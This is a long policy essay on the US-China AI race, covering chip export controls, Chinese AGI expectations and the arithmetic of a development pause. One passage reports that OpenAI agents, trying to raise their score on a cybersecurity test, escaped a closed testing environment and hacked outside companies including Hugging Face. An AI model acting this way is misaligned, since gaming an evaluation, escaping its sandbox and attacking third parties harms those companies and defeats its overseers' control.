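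The essay gives no dates, but its table covers the two events whose timing matters to the rivalry. The first question covers the AI milestone, and the second covers Chinese chip self-sufficiency, which matters because a rival with plenty of its own chips can copy a breakthrough and run it at scale. If superintelligence came in 2028, the world would probably look like the first or second case in the table. If it came in 2040, after Chinese factories had matured, the same technical achievement would lead to the third or fourth. The answers to the questions are therefore less independent than a grid of eight boxes suggests.

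China's approach to AI can change in response to policy. Tighter controls make copying harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence first. They say Beijing might even release an occasional large model to draw the United States into spending on frontier AI while China used cheaper AI in its economy.

They advise choosing the most likely scenario, checking each policy against it, and then asking what harm the policy would do in the most dangerous scenario. They also ask which policies officials could reverse. Refusing to sell chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because Washington can grant a licence next year that it denies today, but it can't recall chips already sold. Refusal also has lasting effects, because a Chinese company that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips may not return to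 American ones.

### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings uses the essay to defend the H200 licences. It argues that if superintelligence were close and only the United States had the chips to reach it, blocking chip exports for a few years might secure a permanent advantage. If not, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. Brookings says that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and concludes that controls should loosen.

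The argument for loosening chip controls if AI levels off is sensible but incomplete, because it holds only if the technology is also easy to copy. Brookings assumes that a world with superintelligence is one where technology is hard to copy, while Sullivan and Feldman treat these as separate questions. In their fifth world, AI levels off but controls remain valuable because catching up is still hard and China is still trying. Brookings does have evidence that copying is easy, since the Chinese company Zhipu used Huawei's chips to build a model with strong coding abilities. That model shows that China can follow, but it doesn't show that China can serve as many users or run as many experiments as the United States.

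Brookings claimed a plateau in late February 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and later evidence has counted against it. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn found that progress had sped up. Even under METR's least favourable assumptions, progress had kept its old pace. Naam's figures on real work at OpenAI show slower growth, but not a plateau.

Brookings also observes that competing models have become hard to tell apart and sell mainly on price. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because it could also happen while all the models improve quickly.

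Superintelligence could still be far off. The median forecast for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050, and accepting it doesn't require believing that progress has stopped. The more a government could lose by selling chips, relative to what it could gain, the more confident it must be that superintelligence is not near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling gains the United States 1 unit if superintelligence is not near and loses it 9 if it is. Selling is then worthwhile only if the chance of a near arrival is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With stakes like these, believing that superintelligence is probably not near is too weak a reason to sell. Someone who thinks the possible loss is small, because the arrival of the first superintelligence would decide little, could support selling even if a near arrival were much more likely.

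### How long controls take to work

A ban on chip sales takes about one to two years to affect AI systems, because a company would have needed that long to install the chips, train a model on them and release it. A ban on chipmaking equipment takes about five years to have an effect. Factories keep the machines they already have, so the ban works by preventing expansion, and new machines would have needed testing before they could make chips for data centres. Controls on memory and design software fall in between. A ban on rented compute can work within months because the chips are already running.

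| Measure | In force | Effect on Chinese AI systems from about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First chip controls | October 2022 | 2024 |
| Further equipment controls | December 2024 | 2030 |
| H200 licences, had sales gone ahead | January 2026 | 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Match Act, if its limits take hold in 2027 | 2027 | 2032 |

If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's date, only the measures on chips and rentals would matter by then. If it arrives in mid-2030, Lifland's date, the 2024 equipment rules would just be starting to have an effect. The Match Act would matter mostly in the 2030s.

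Chip restrictions could matter if AI takes off between 2028 and 2035, a period that sceptics of the policy leave out. They argue that the location of the chips is already settled if takeoff comes before 2028, and that China will have built its own supply if it comes after 2035. In the invented distribution used earlier to compare the arrival dates of the automated coder and Chinese EUV, the coder has a 40% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2035, when restrictions on equipment would be holding down Chinese production. Those restrictions could also matter if the coder arrived earlier but takeoff were slow, because the number of chips China could make in 2031 would affect how many copies of an AI it could run during the transition.

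The sceptics also argue that in a gradual transition, the country that uses AI most widely gains more than the one that owns the chips. But a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of AI. If American companies ran equally good models on ten times as much compute as Chinese companies, they could deploy about ten times as many AI workers. They might rent some of these workers to Chinese customers, but Washington could cut off the service.

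Chips and the machines that make them also lose their importance at different speeds. If imported H200s made up half of China's compute at the end of 2026 and the total then doubled every year, the same chips would be an eighth of the total at the end of 2028 and about 0.1% at the end of 2035. Selling chips is therefore harmful if the milestone is near but does almost no direct harm if it is distant. A lithography machine can keep making chips for many years, so selling one matters more the later the milestone comes.

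Restricting maintenance is an exception among the slow measures because it could reduce the output of machines already in China. The original Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some of those machines. The version that went forward in December only requires them to get American permission. Congress thus softened the part of the equipment bill that would have worked fastest, which one would not expect from legislators preparing for 2028.

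### Whether selling chips slows Chinese self-sufficiency

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that Chinese companies will buy from Nvidia if they can, leaving Huawei with fewer customers, less money for research and fewer engineers finding faults in its software. They therefore believe a ban shields China's chip industry from foreign competition better than any tariff could.

The H200 licences hardly tested the idea, because so few chips were shipped. Beijing's response is more informative, because China approved some imports but attached conditions designed to keep its companies moving towards domestic chips. The Chinese government can limit purchases whenever its own chip industry needs customers, so it will not let American sales displace that industry for long.

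Huawei has enough customers but is short of working processors and memory. As long as it can sell everything it makes, an Nvidia H200 in a Chinese data centre adds to the country's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. The argument that H200 sales take business from Huawei would become stronger if Chinese production grew enough for the two companies to compete for the same orders. Sales could reduce Huawei's prices and profits before then, though state money could make up for some of the loss.

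The case for selling to China is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Chinese chipmakers prefer foreign tools, so the controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers gain domestic market share recently by giving them customers they would otherwise have lacked. But selling China those tools to delay its self-sufficiency would let it make advanced chips, which is much of the reason it wants to be self-sufficient.

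Even a successful delay might bring little benefit. Under the same invented distributions, delaying Chinese EUV by three years would lower its chance of arriving before the automated coder from 17% to 9%, and a one-year delay would lower it by about three percentage points. In exchange, China would have more compute in the late 2020s, when the automated coder is most likely to arrive.

### Who gains from a near date

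The people who expect superintelligence soonest often work at the companies trying to build it. According to Segal, leaders of the frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to hold and believe superintelligence could come within three to five years. Forecasting a near date attracts investors and makes a company look like a national asset. If the government then keeps chips from Chinese competitors, American developers also benefit from the restrictions. Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls as an implicit subsidy because they hold back American companies' strongest rivals and steer private money towards the American companies.

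Nvidia is in a more awkward position because its American customers buy more chips when they think a major AI milestone is close, but the same belief is the best argument for banning sales to China. The company can promote rapid progress to investors while telling officials that controls will backfire. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Nvidia used the argument that controls would backfire to lobby against the remote-access rule. Among officials, forecasts of a near date help those who want emergency powers or a large programme, while forecasts of a distant one make it easier to trade chips for something else.

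A forecast can also make an AI milestone arrive sooner. When senior officials call leadership in AI a national priority, companies expect helpful rules and faster permits, and investors take more risk. Sullivan and Feldman think these expectations may lead to more investment than a slow appropriation from Congress would. That investment buys compute, which speeds up research.

The effect is probably modest. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of AI progress comes from adding compute. If a confident forecast raised the growth of compute by a fifth, progress would go about a tenth faster, and a five-year wait would shrink by five to six months. Limits on electricity and chip production would reduce even that gain. A forecast could also lengthen the wait if it drew in too much money too early, because investors can lose patience when a promised date passes or panic about a bubble before the technology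 has matured.

Expectations about policy also affect behaviour. In the days before the remote-access rule, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity in overseas data centres. A government that discusses a control for months gives its targets time to prepare, and that preparation matters most if the milestone is near.

### Forecasts, trade and lobbying

If forecasts had driven policy, controls should have tightened in the spring of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median forecasts for the automated coder more than a year closer that April, but Washington kept the H200 offer open and did not restrict the rental market until November. The remote-access rule was in the works before the AI Futures Project made its largest revision, although both came in the same month. Nvidia had warned in July that such a proposal could have "a material impact" on its business, and the bills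 in Congress had also been in preparation for months.

The measures are mixed evidence that the government expected a decisive AI system soon. A government worried about 2027 or 2028 would close the rental market. But the same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, and with it the control on exporting model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That control was never enforced and would not have stopped a thief, but a government that expected a decisive system soon would have had good reason to replace it with something stronger.

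Trade bargaining explains some decisions better than beliefs about timing do. In late 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Nothing about AI progress had changed; the suspension was part of a truce between Trump and Xi Jinping in which China postponed new limits on rare earth exports. The 25% charge on H200 sales also makes more sense as a commercial term than as a security measure, because giving the Treasury a share of the price does not reduce any danger the chips pose.

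The November rule fits this account less well. It came shortly before Trump was due to travel to Asia and meet Xi, according to a Reuters report cited in 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with, but a president concerned only with a smooth meeting would have waited. The government seems to have been divided. According to the Bureau's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it.

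Nvidia's changing influence explains much of the rest. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million opposing it. A year later Banks's tougher proposal survived the same stage. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, says the scandal gave the bills new momentum, in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Within hours of Huang's resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson also described a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

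Official texts are an imperfect guide to what officials believe, because regulators have to cite grounds that the law recognises, and a classified estimate of when China might build AGI would not appear in the Federal Register. The public record still suggests that forecasts influenced American policy mainly through the general idea that compute would decide who led in AI. That idea has supported export controls since 2022, but decisions to loosen or tighten them have mostly followed trade talks and Nvidia's standing in Washington. A Chinese analyst who inferred America's expected date for AGI from its export rules would have concluded in January 2026 that American officials thought AGI was distant, and in November that they thought it was close, although neither change in the rules seems to have come from a forecast.

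## What Chinese policy suggests about Beijing's expectations

The Chinese government publishes long-range plans for AI with target years, but its main recent plans set dates for the use of AI, not for any level of capability. Analysts therefore have to infer when China expects AGI from what the government pays for, which chips it lets companies import, and how its officials talk.

Judging by this record, Beijing doesn't seem to expect a decisive milestone before 2030, but a chip shortage would force even a government in a great hurry to do many of the same things.

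### Target years in Chinese plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its main AI policy in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The programme aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have fully entered a "smart society". Because the penetration targets combine devices with agents, sales of AI phones could account for much of the progress towards them.

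The follow-up policy for factories also focuses on adoption. Officials plan to select 1,000 companies as models for the rest, according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

The years 2030 and 2035 in Chinese policy are weak evidence of when Beijing expects AGI, because they follow the political calendar. The current five-year plan ends in 2030, and the State Council ties 2035 to a general goal of modernising the country. In 2017, China had already chosen 2030 as its date for becoming a world leader in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Officials would probably have picked the same dates without considering AI milestones such as an automated coder.

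China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan 2026 2030*, that mention is a brief phrase, "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies.

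A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages and infers that the drafters probably don't understand its importance. But a government might also say little about a project it considered vital. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, offers better evidence in DigiChina by comparing two documents. General AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's work report for 2026, which suggests that officials see it as worth pursuing but not urgent. She adds that the Chinese term means "general-purpose AI" and emphasizes the range of uses rather than human-like intelligence. However, it is also the usual Chinese translation of AGI, so the wording alone is weak evidence of which meaning officials intended.

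In the passage on computing power, the government promises "feasibility studies" for very large AI computing clusters, at a time when American companies were already building theirs. If it had expected an automated coder in 2028, it would have had little time for studies. It also calls for better advanced chip manufacturing, equipment, processors and memory, without naming a quantity or a year.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At the second, Xi Jinping spoke of seizing a critical moment to "win superiority" in AI, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software and to keep the work oriented towards applications.

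Technology takes up about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). But the January 2026 session also dealt with nuclear fusion and quantum computing, and Xi's theme was "steady progress", according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) lists carrying out AI Plus and improving AI governance among the priorities the Politburo set in July for the rest of the year, and does not mention AGI.

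### Where the money goes

Most of the known state support goes to chips, domestic hardware and adoption. It includes the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. The finance ministry has also proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when agencies compare bids, according to Charles Sun of Yale in DigiChina. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, though that figure covers every kind of technology.

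American spending is mostly private. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, that American companies might spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027, driven by their race to AGI. China's entire chip fund is less than 5% of that. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out spending by Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and because many American data centres serve customers rather than train new models.

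China could afford more frontier training if it had the chips. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke on the same podcast, used $5–10 billion as a rough cost for training a frontier model. At that price, the chip fund would pay for five to nine attempts. But because China can't buy enough chips abroad, even a government desperate to train the best model might put its money into chip factories first. Low spending on frontier training is therefore weaker evidence of Beijing's expectations than it would be of Washington's.

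China's conditions on H200 imports are better evidence, because Beijing had a choice. If Chinese leaders had expected a decisive milestone by 2028, they should have wanted every H200 they could get, since their own chipmaking could not mature in time. Instead, they gave up near-term computing power to build a stronger chip industry later.

Chinese officials may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply of Nvidia chips again. That is a good reason to avoid depending on them for a decade, but a government that expected the decisive years of AI competition to come soon would have stockpiled them while it could.

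### The case that China expects a long contest

Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders think AI will transform the economy but don't organise their policy around AGI. They want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, much as they earlier spread computers and the internet. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts had long insisted that China was not AGI-pilled.

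On this reading, Chinese companies follow the American frontier a few months behind, release many of their models openly and compete on price, while the state builds up industry. Chinese officials are also trying to get more out of existing hardware. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina that the government is building a national network to send computing jobs to underused data centres. She thinks it is focusing on reducing waste because it can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also describes a bet on self-reliance and wide adoption, though she warns that it may not succeed.

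Chinese AI engineers often sound unhurried too. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that engineers at leading Chinese laboratories say they still trail American companies by months or more, and that some consider an existential threat from AI distant. The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart.

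A government could expect AGI as early as 2029 and still choose to follow the leading country, if it also expected takeoff to be slow enough for a country seven months behind to see what worked and copy it. China's patience may therefore be better evidence of how fast its leaders expect takeoff to be than of when they expect AGI.

### The case that China is racing

The five-year plan also contains much fiercer language. Chorzempa quotes a call to "storm heavily fortified positions" and a promise to win the "strategic initiative" in international competition. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government is prepared to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced fields. Yet Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Readers can find support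 in the plan whether they already believe that China is racing or that it isn't.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. Edelman believes competition motivates China more than the United States, where he thinks politicians mostly use the race to justify policies they already want. But he agrees with Chan that China is pursuing applications, so on his view it could be racing hard towards something other than AGI.

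The strongest support for the racing view comes from leaders of Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not superintelligence.

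These executives do not speak for the state, and like American executives, they have investors to attract. They may still influence the state, since officials who want to know how close AGI is will probably ask them first.

The Party's publications have begun to discuss extreme outcomes. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. China's internet regulator had already written in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humans for control. Chinese officials clearly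 know the idea of an intelligence explosion, but neither warning, as reported, gave a date for one.

Both readings may be partly right if Beijing has no fixed view of when a milestone will arrive and would speed up its AI development once convinced that one was near. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing to speed up once the United States has superintelligence, but it might be too late to catch up by then, so a cautious government would want to start earlier.

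### Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave Chinese leaders a chance to react to a sudden American advance in 2026. The model was so good at finding unknown security flaws in software that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public.

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates some of the Chinese commentary. One writer described the restricted release as a high-stakes bet that publicising the danger would make others improve their defences. Founder Park, a publication for startup founders, was pessimistic about the future of open laboratories with weaker models.

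Chinese officials focused on the military uses of Anthropic's Mythos. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, they thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They had no immediate plans to act against American developers but were preparing countermeasures. The Next Web reports that the options included sanctions and a list of restricted American AI companies, to be used if Washington acted first.

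Chinese companies aimed to match Mythos. In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. Tang was predicting that China would catch up with an existing American system, which fits a strategy of following at least as well as a race to be first.

In July, Chinese regulators considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The article describes three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Beijing could let the company release the model openly, give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret inside laboratories and the government.

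These reactions don't require a belief that AGI is near, because a powerful hacking tool is alarming on its own. But Mythos also exposed a weakness in the strategy of following, because Chinese companies can't train their models on the answers of an American system they can't use. If American companies kept more of their best models private, following would become harder, and Beijing would have more reason to fund its own frontier research, regardless of when it expected AGI.

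### How Chinese media covered *AI 2027*

Some researchers have tried to infer Beijing's expectations from what Chinese media leave out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines how Chinese-language sites presented the scenario. The researchers searched news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, mostly for items from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the scenario came out. They studied nine in detail: one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

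The news article, which ran on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline that left out everything about China. One of the videos, a 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, ended before the sections on the race with China and the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Two blog posts also left out the rivalry. The other five items covered it at least briefly, although one blogger thinly disguised China as "East Big" and another presented the scenario as science fiction.

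Among the items with published view counts, the forum thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had the most, about 155,000. The two videos had 844 and 105. Many Zhihu users complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A Chinese official could easily draw the same conclusion. A vivid American forecast might then make Beijing more suspicious of Washington without making it expect AGI any sooner.

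The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China, even though one of its endings includes the fall of the Chinese government. The researchers suggest that if Beijing saw AGI as critical to security, it might block such forecasts more consistently, enforce a more uniform line in domestic discussion and promote official messages about China's AI ambitions. The website's availability could mean that Beijing did not yet see AGI this way.

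The evidence for that is thin. The sample is small and covers a few days, and the researchers don't compare it with coverage of other stories about US-China rivalry. Writers may have cut the sensitive parts themselves to protect their accounts, or editors may have cut them without orders from above. Censors also tend to care most about material that could mobilise many people, and few people saw most of these posts. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and treat censorship as one signal to watch alongside others.

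### Why the causes are hard to read

China wanted its own chip industry and a leading position in AI before the United States imposed its broad chip controls in 2022, and before most current forecasts existed. According to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Xi called AI a strategic means of winning the initiative in global technological competition at the Politburo's first AI session in 2018. So the chip drive can't be simply a response to the controls or the forecasts.

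US export controls may have increased China's investment in chips. Chan thinks they gave Chinese policymakers and companies a strong reason to reproduce the entire chip supply chain at home. Edelman asks whether Xi could have won enough domestic support for such costly investment without American pressure, and says "we may never know". Comparing the new five-year plan with the last one doesn't help much, because the controls and the boom in generative AI both came between them, and either could explain why AI and chips are more prominent in the new plan.

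Chinese leaders also say different things to different audiences. At an international conference in July 2026, Xi praised openness, said AI should always be under human control and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, he had talked to the Politburo about winning. He may have meant both, but neither speech was a private forecast. China can also keep a major project out of its public plans, as it did with the Shenzhen EUV prototype.

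Evidence helps show whether China is racing towards AGI or preparing for a long contest only if it is more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and would expect a large chip programme 95% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. Seeing one raises the estimate only to 31%. Suppose the observer would also expect the government to merge its leading laboratories 30% of the time if China is racing and 3% if it isn't. Seeing a merger would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%, while seeing none would lower it only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why years of reports about Chinese chip investment have done so little to settle the dispute.

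Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers confuse Chinese ambitions with achievements, resources with useful capabilities, and single examples with the whole country. Tests over the previous year consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up. A target in a Chinese plan is evidence of what officials want, but it may reveal little about what they expect.

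### Signs that Beijing's date has moved

If Chinese leaders came to expect a decisive AI milestone within two or three years, they would have less reason to protect industries that need a decade to mature. They would probably concentrate computing power in a few large training projects, accept almost any terms to get foreign chips, and hide more of their best work.

| Sign of a nearer date | Record in 2025 and 2026 | Another possible explanation |
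| --- | --- | --- |
| The state puts most new chips into one or two training projects | Plans to study very large clusters and share idle capacity | Saving money and electricity |
| Beijing lets companies buy all the foreign chips they can | Conditions on H200 imports | A temporary shortage of domestic chips |
| Companies stop publishing their best models | Regulators considered limits on foreign access | Fear of cyberattacks, or a wish to charge for the models |
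| Annual policy documents include goals for general AI | A mention in the five-year plan, but not in the 2026 work report | A fashionable phrase |
| Censors block foreign AGI forecasts | *AI 2027* stayed accessible in April 2025 | Wider political censorship |

Several of these changes together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone. For example, regulators discussed access limits after Mythos had made the danger of cyberattacks obvious. Their discussion would look more like preparation for a race if the state also began directing chips to the companies concerned.

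Beijing might also react to American news before any Chinese breakthrough. Zilan Qian told Mint that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese ones, because American systems are more advanced. Chinese officials who rely on Chinese companies for information may therefore be slow to change their forecasts, then change them abruptly after an American release or a leak.

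The United States has made one of the best signs of Beijing's expectations harder to observe. While Nvidia could sell H200s to China, outsiders could compare the number Beijing allowed in with the number on offer. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, and the November rule restricted overseas rentals. If China now became desperate for foreign computing power, much of the new demand would go to smugglers, whose sales aren't public.

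## Whether near dates make states slow down or negotiate

A government that thinks a milestone is close can speed up, slow down or talk to its rival, and talking doesn't commit it to slowing down. In 2026 leaders and employees of American AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research. In the same months the US government opened talks with China about AI risks, while President Trump refused to slow American development.

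### The calls to slow down

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their premise was the companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

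The signatories asked Washington to support "an international effort", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The request depends on China being willing to take part, but not on how far behind China is, because China would slow down too if it joined.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei is also worried about China. Shortly before the July letter, he warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than American ones and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation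 operations", according to Willison (2026). The delay he wanted is about as long as the 12–24-month lead Anthropic hoped in May to create, and probably longer than the lead it thought existed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already moved in this direction after an accident. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. His reasoning does not depend on how far behind China is. In September he agreed with Amodei and promised to match the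 commitment on evaluators, which would shrink a lead much less than a pause would.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A delay by one company barely affects the American lead if its competitors carry on, so his position doesn't depend on a view about China either.

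On 26 September Trump said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put it at two years. He told reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race models a longer lead leaves more room for caution, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going, much as the fictional American government does in *AI 2027*.

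### How many months a lead can buy

Estimates of the US lead over China differ by a factor of three. In August the AI Futures Project put it at about seven months. Jie Tang of Z.ai expected China to match Mythos before the end of the year, which implies a gap of about eight months, since Mythos was publicly known by early May. Trump put the lead at 12 to 24 months but didn't say what he was comparing.

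These estimates may differ partly because they compare different models. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a seven-month gap between public models means an eleven-month gap between the models each side has. I would still plan on the shorter estimates. Tang had a reason to make the gap sound small, and Trump had a reason to make it sound large, but the AI Futures Project, which has studied the question in detail, gives a figure close to Tang's.

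Let *L* be the lead, measured in months of progress at the usual American pace. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of that pace while the follower moves at a fraction *f* of it, the follower catches up after

*L* / (*f* − *r*) months.

The table assumes that China keeps moving at the usual American pace, so *f* = 1. The last two columns give the position if the United States stops completely for one or two years.

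| Lead at the start | Full stop can last | Half speed can last | After stopping for one year | After stopping for two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (AI Futures Project) | 7 months | 14 months | China 5 months ahead | China 17 months ahead |
| 12 months (Trump's lowest figure) | 12 months | 24 months | Level | China 12 months ahead |
| 18 months (Trump's "maybe") | 18 months | 36 months | US 6 months ahead | China 6 months ahead |
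| 24 months (the longest he mentioned) | 24 months | 48 months | US 12 months ahead | Level |

With a seven-month lead, the United States couldn't pause alone for "an extra year or two" without falling behind. It would need China to slow down as well, by agreement or because of export controls. For the lead to last through a one-year pause, Chinese progress would have to fall to 58% of the usual American pace. For a two-year pause, it would have to fall to 29%. Because most export controls take a year or more to affect AI systems, Washington would have to tighten them well before the pause began.

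If Trump's higher figures are right, the United States could manage a one-year pause. Oddly, he rejects a slowdown while believing in the conditions that would make one easiest for the country to manage.

Some safety measures don't use up a country's lead in AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that the best-known American safety bills concentrate on a few requirements, such as making the largest companies disclose the rules they set for their models' behaviour. Disclosing those rules delays a company far less than halting a training run.

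### How theft shortens a pause

A stolen model normally goes out of date as its owner builds better ones. During a pause it remains as good as anything the owner has, so a pause makes theft more valuable.

Suppose the United States stops AI development with a seven-month lead, and a rival's spies steal its best model two months later. If the rival needs another month to get the model running, the lead lasts three months. If the spies steal only the training recipe and the rival needs three months to use it, the lead lasts five months. These delays are hypothetical. A rival with few chips would also still run fewer copies of the model than the United States.

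Developers can distill a model by training their own on its answers, without breaking into the company's systems. Chinese developers could therefore keep distilling a company's best model if it stopped training new ones but kept selling that one. If this raised their pace by 40%, a seven-month lead would last five months. The company could withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it would lose revenue.

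In a memo, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If he is right, better security would support a pause as much as a longer lead would, and would be useful even if nobody paused.

### Whether a spent lead can be won back

If China caught up during a pause, the United States would still have far more compute and might pull ahead again, though slowly unless AI was already speeding up research. If Chinese progress then ran at 80% of the American pace, the United States would need 35 months to rebuild a seven-month lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a large advantage in chips has gained the United States only about seven months so far, which also suggests that regaining a lead could be slow.

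If the United States paused AI development in 2028, it would have a fair chance of recovering its lead because China would still be short of chips. A pause in the late 2030s could make the loss permanent. A near date for the milestone can therefore make slowing down feel more dangerous even though the lost lead would be easier to recover.

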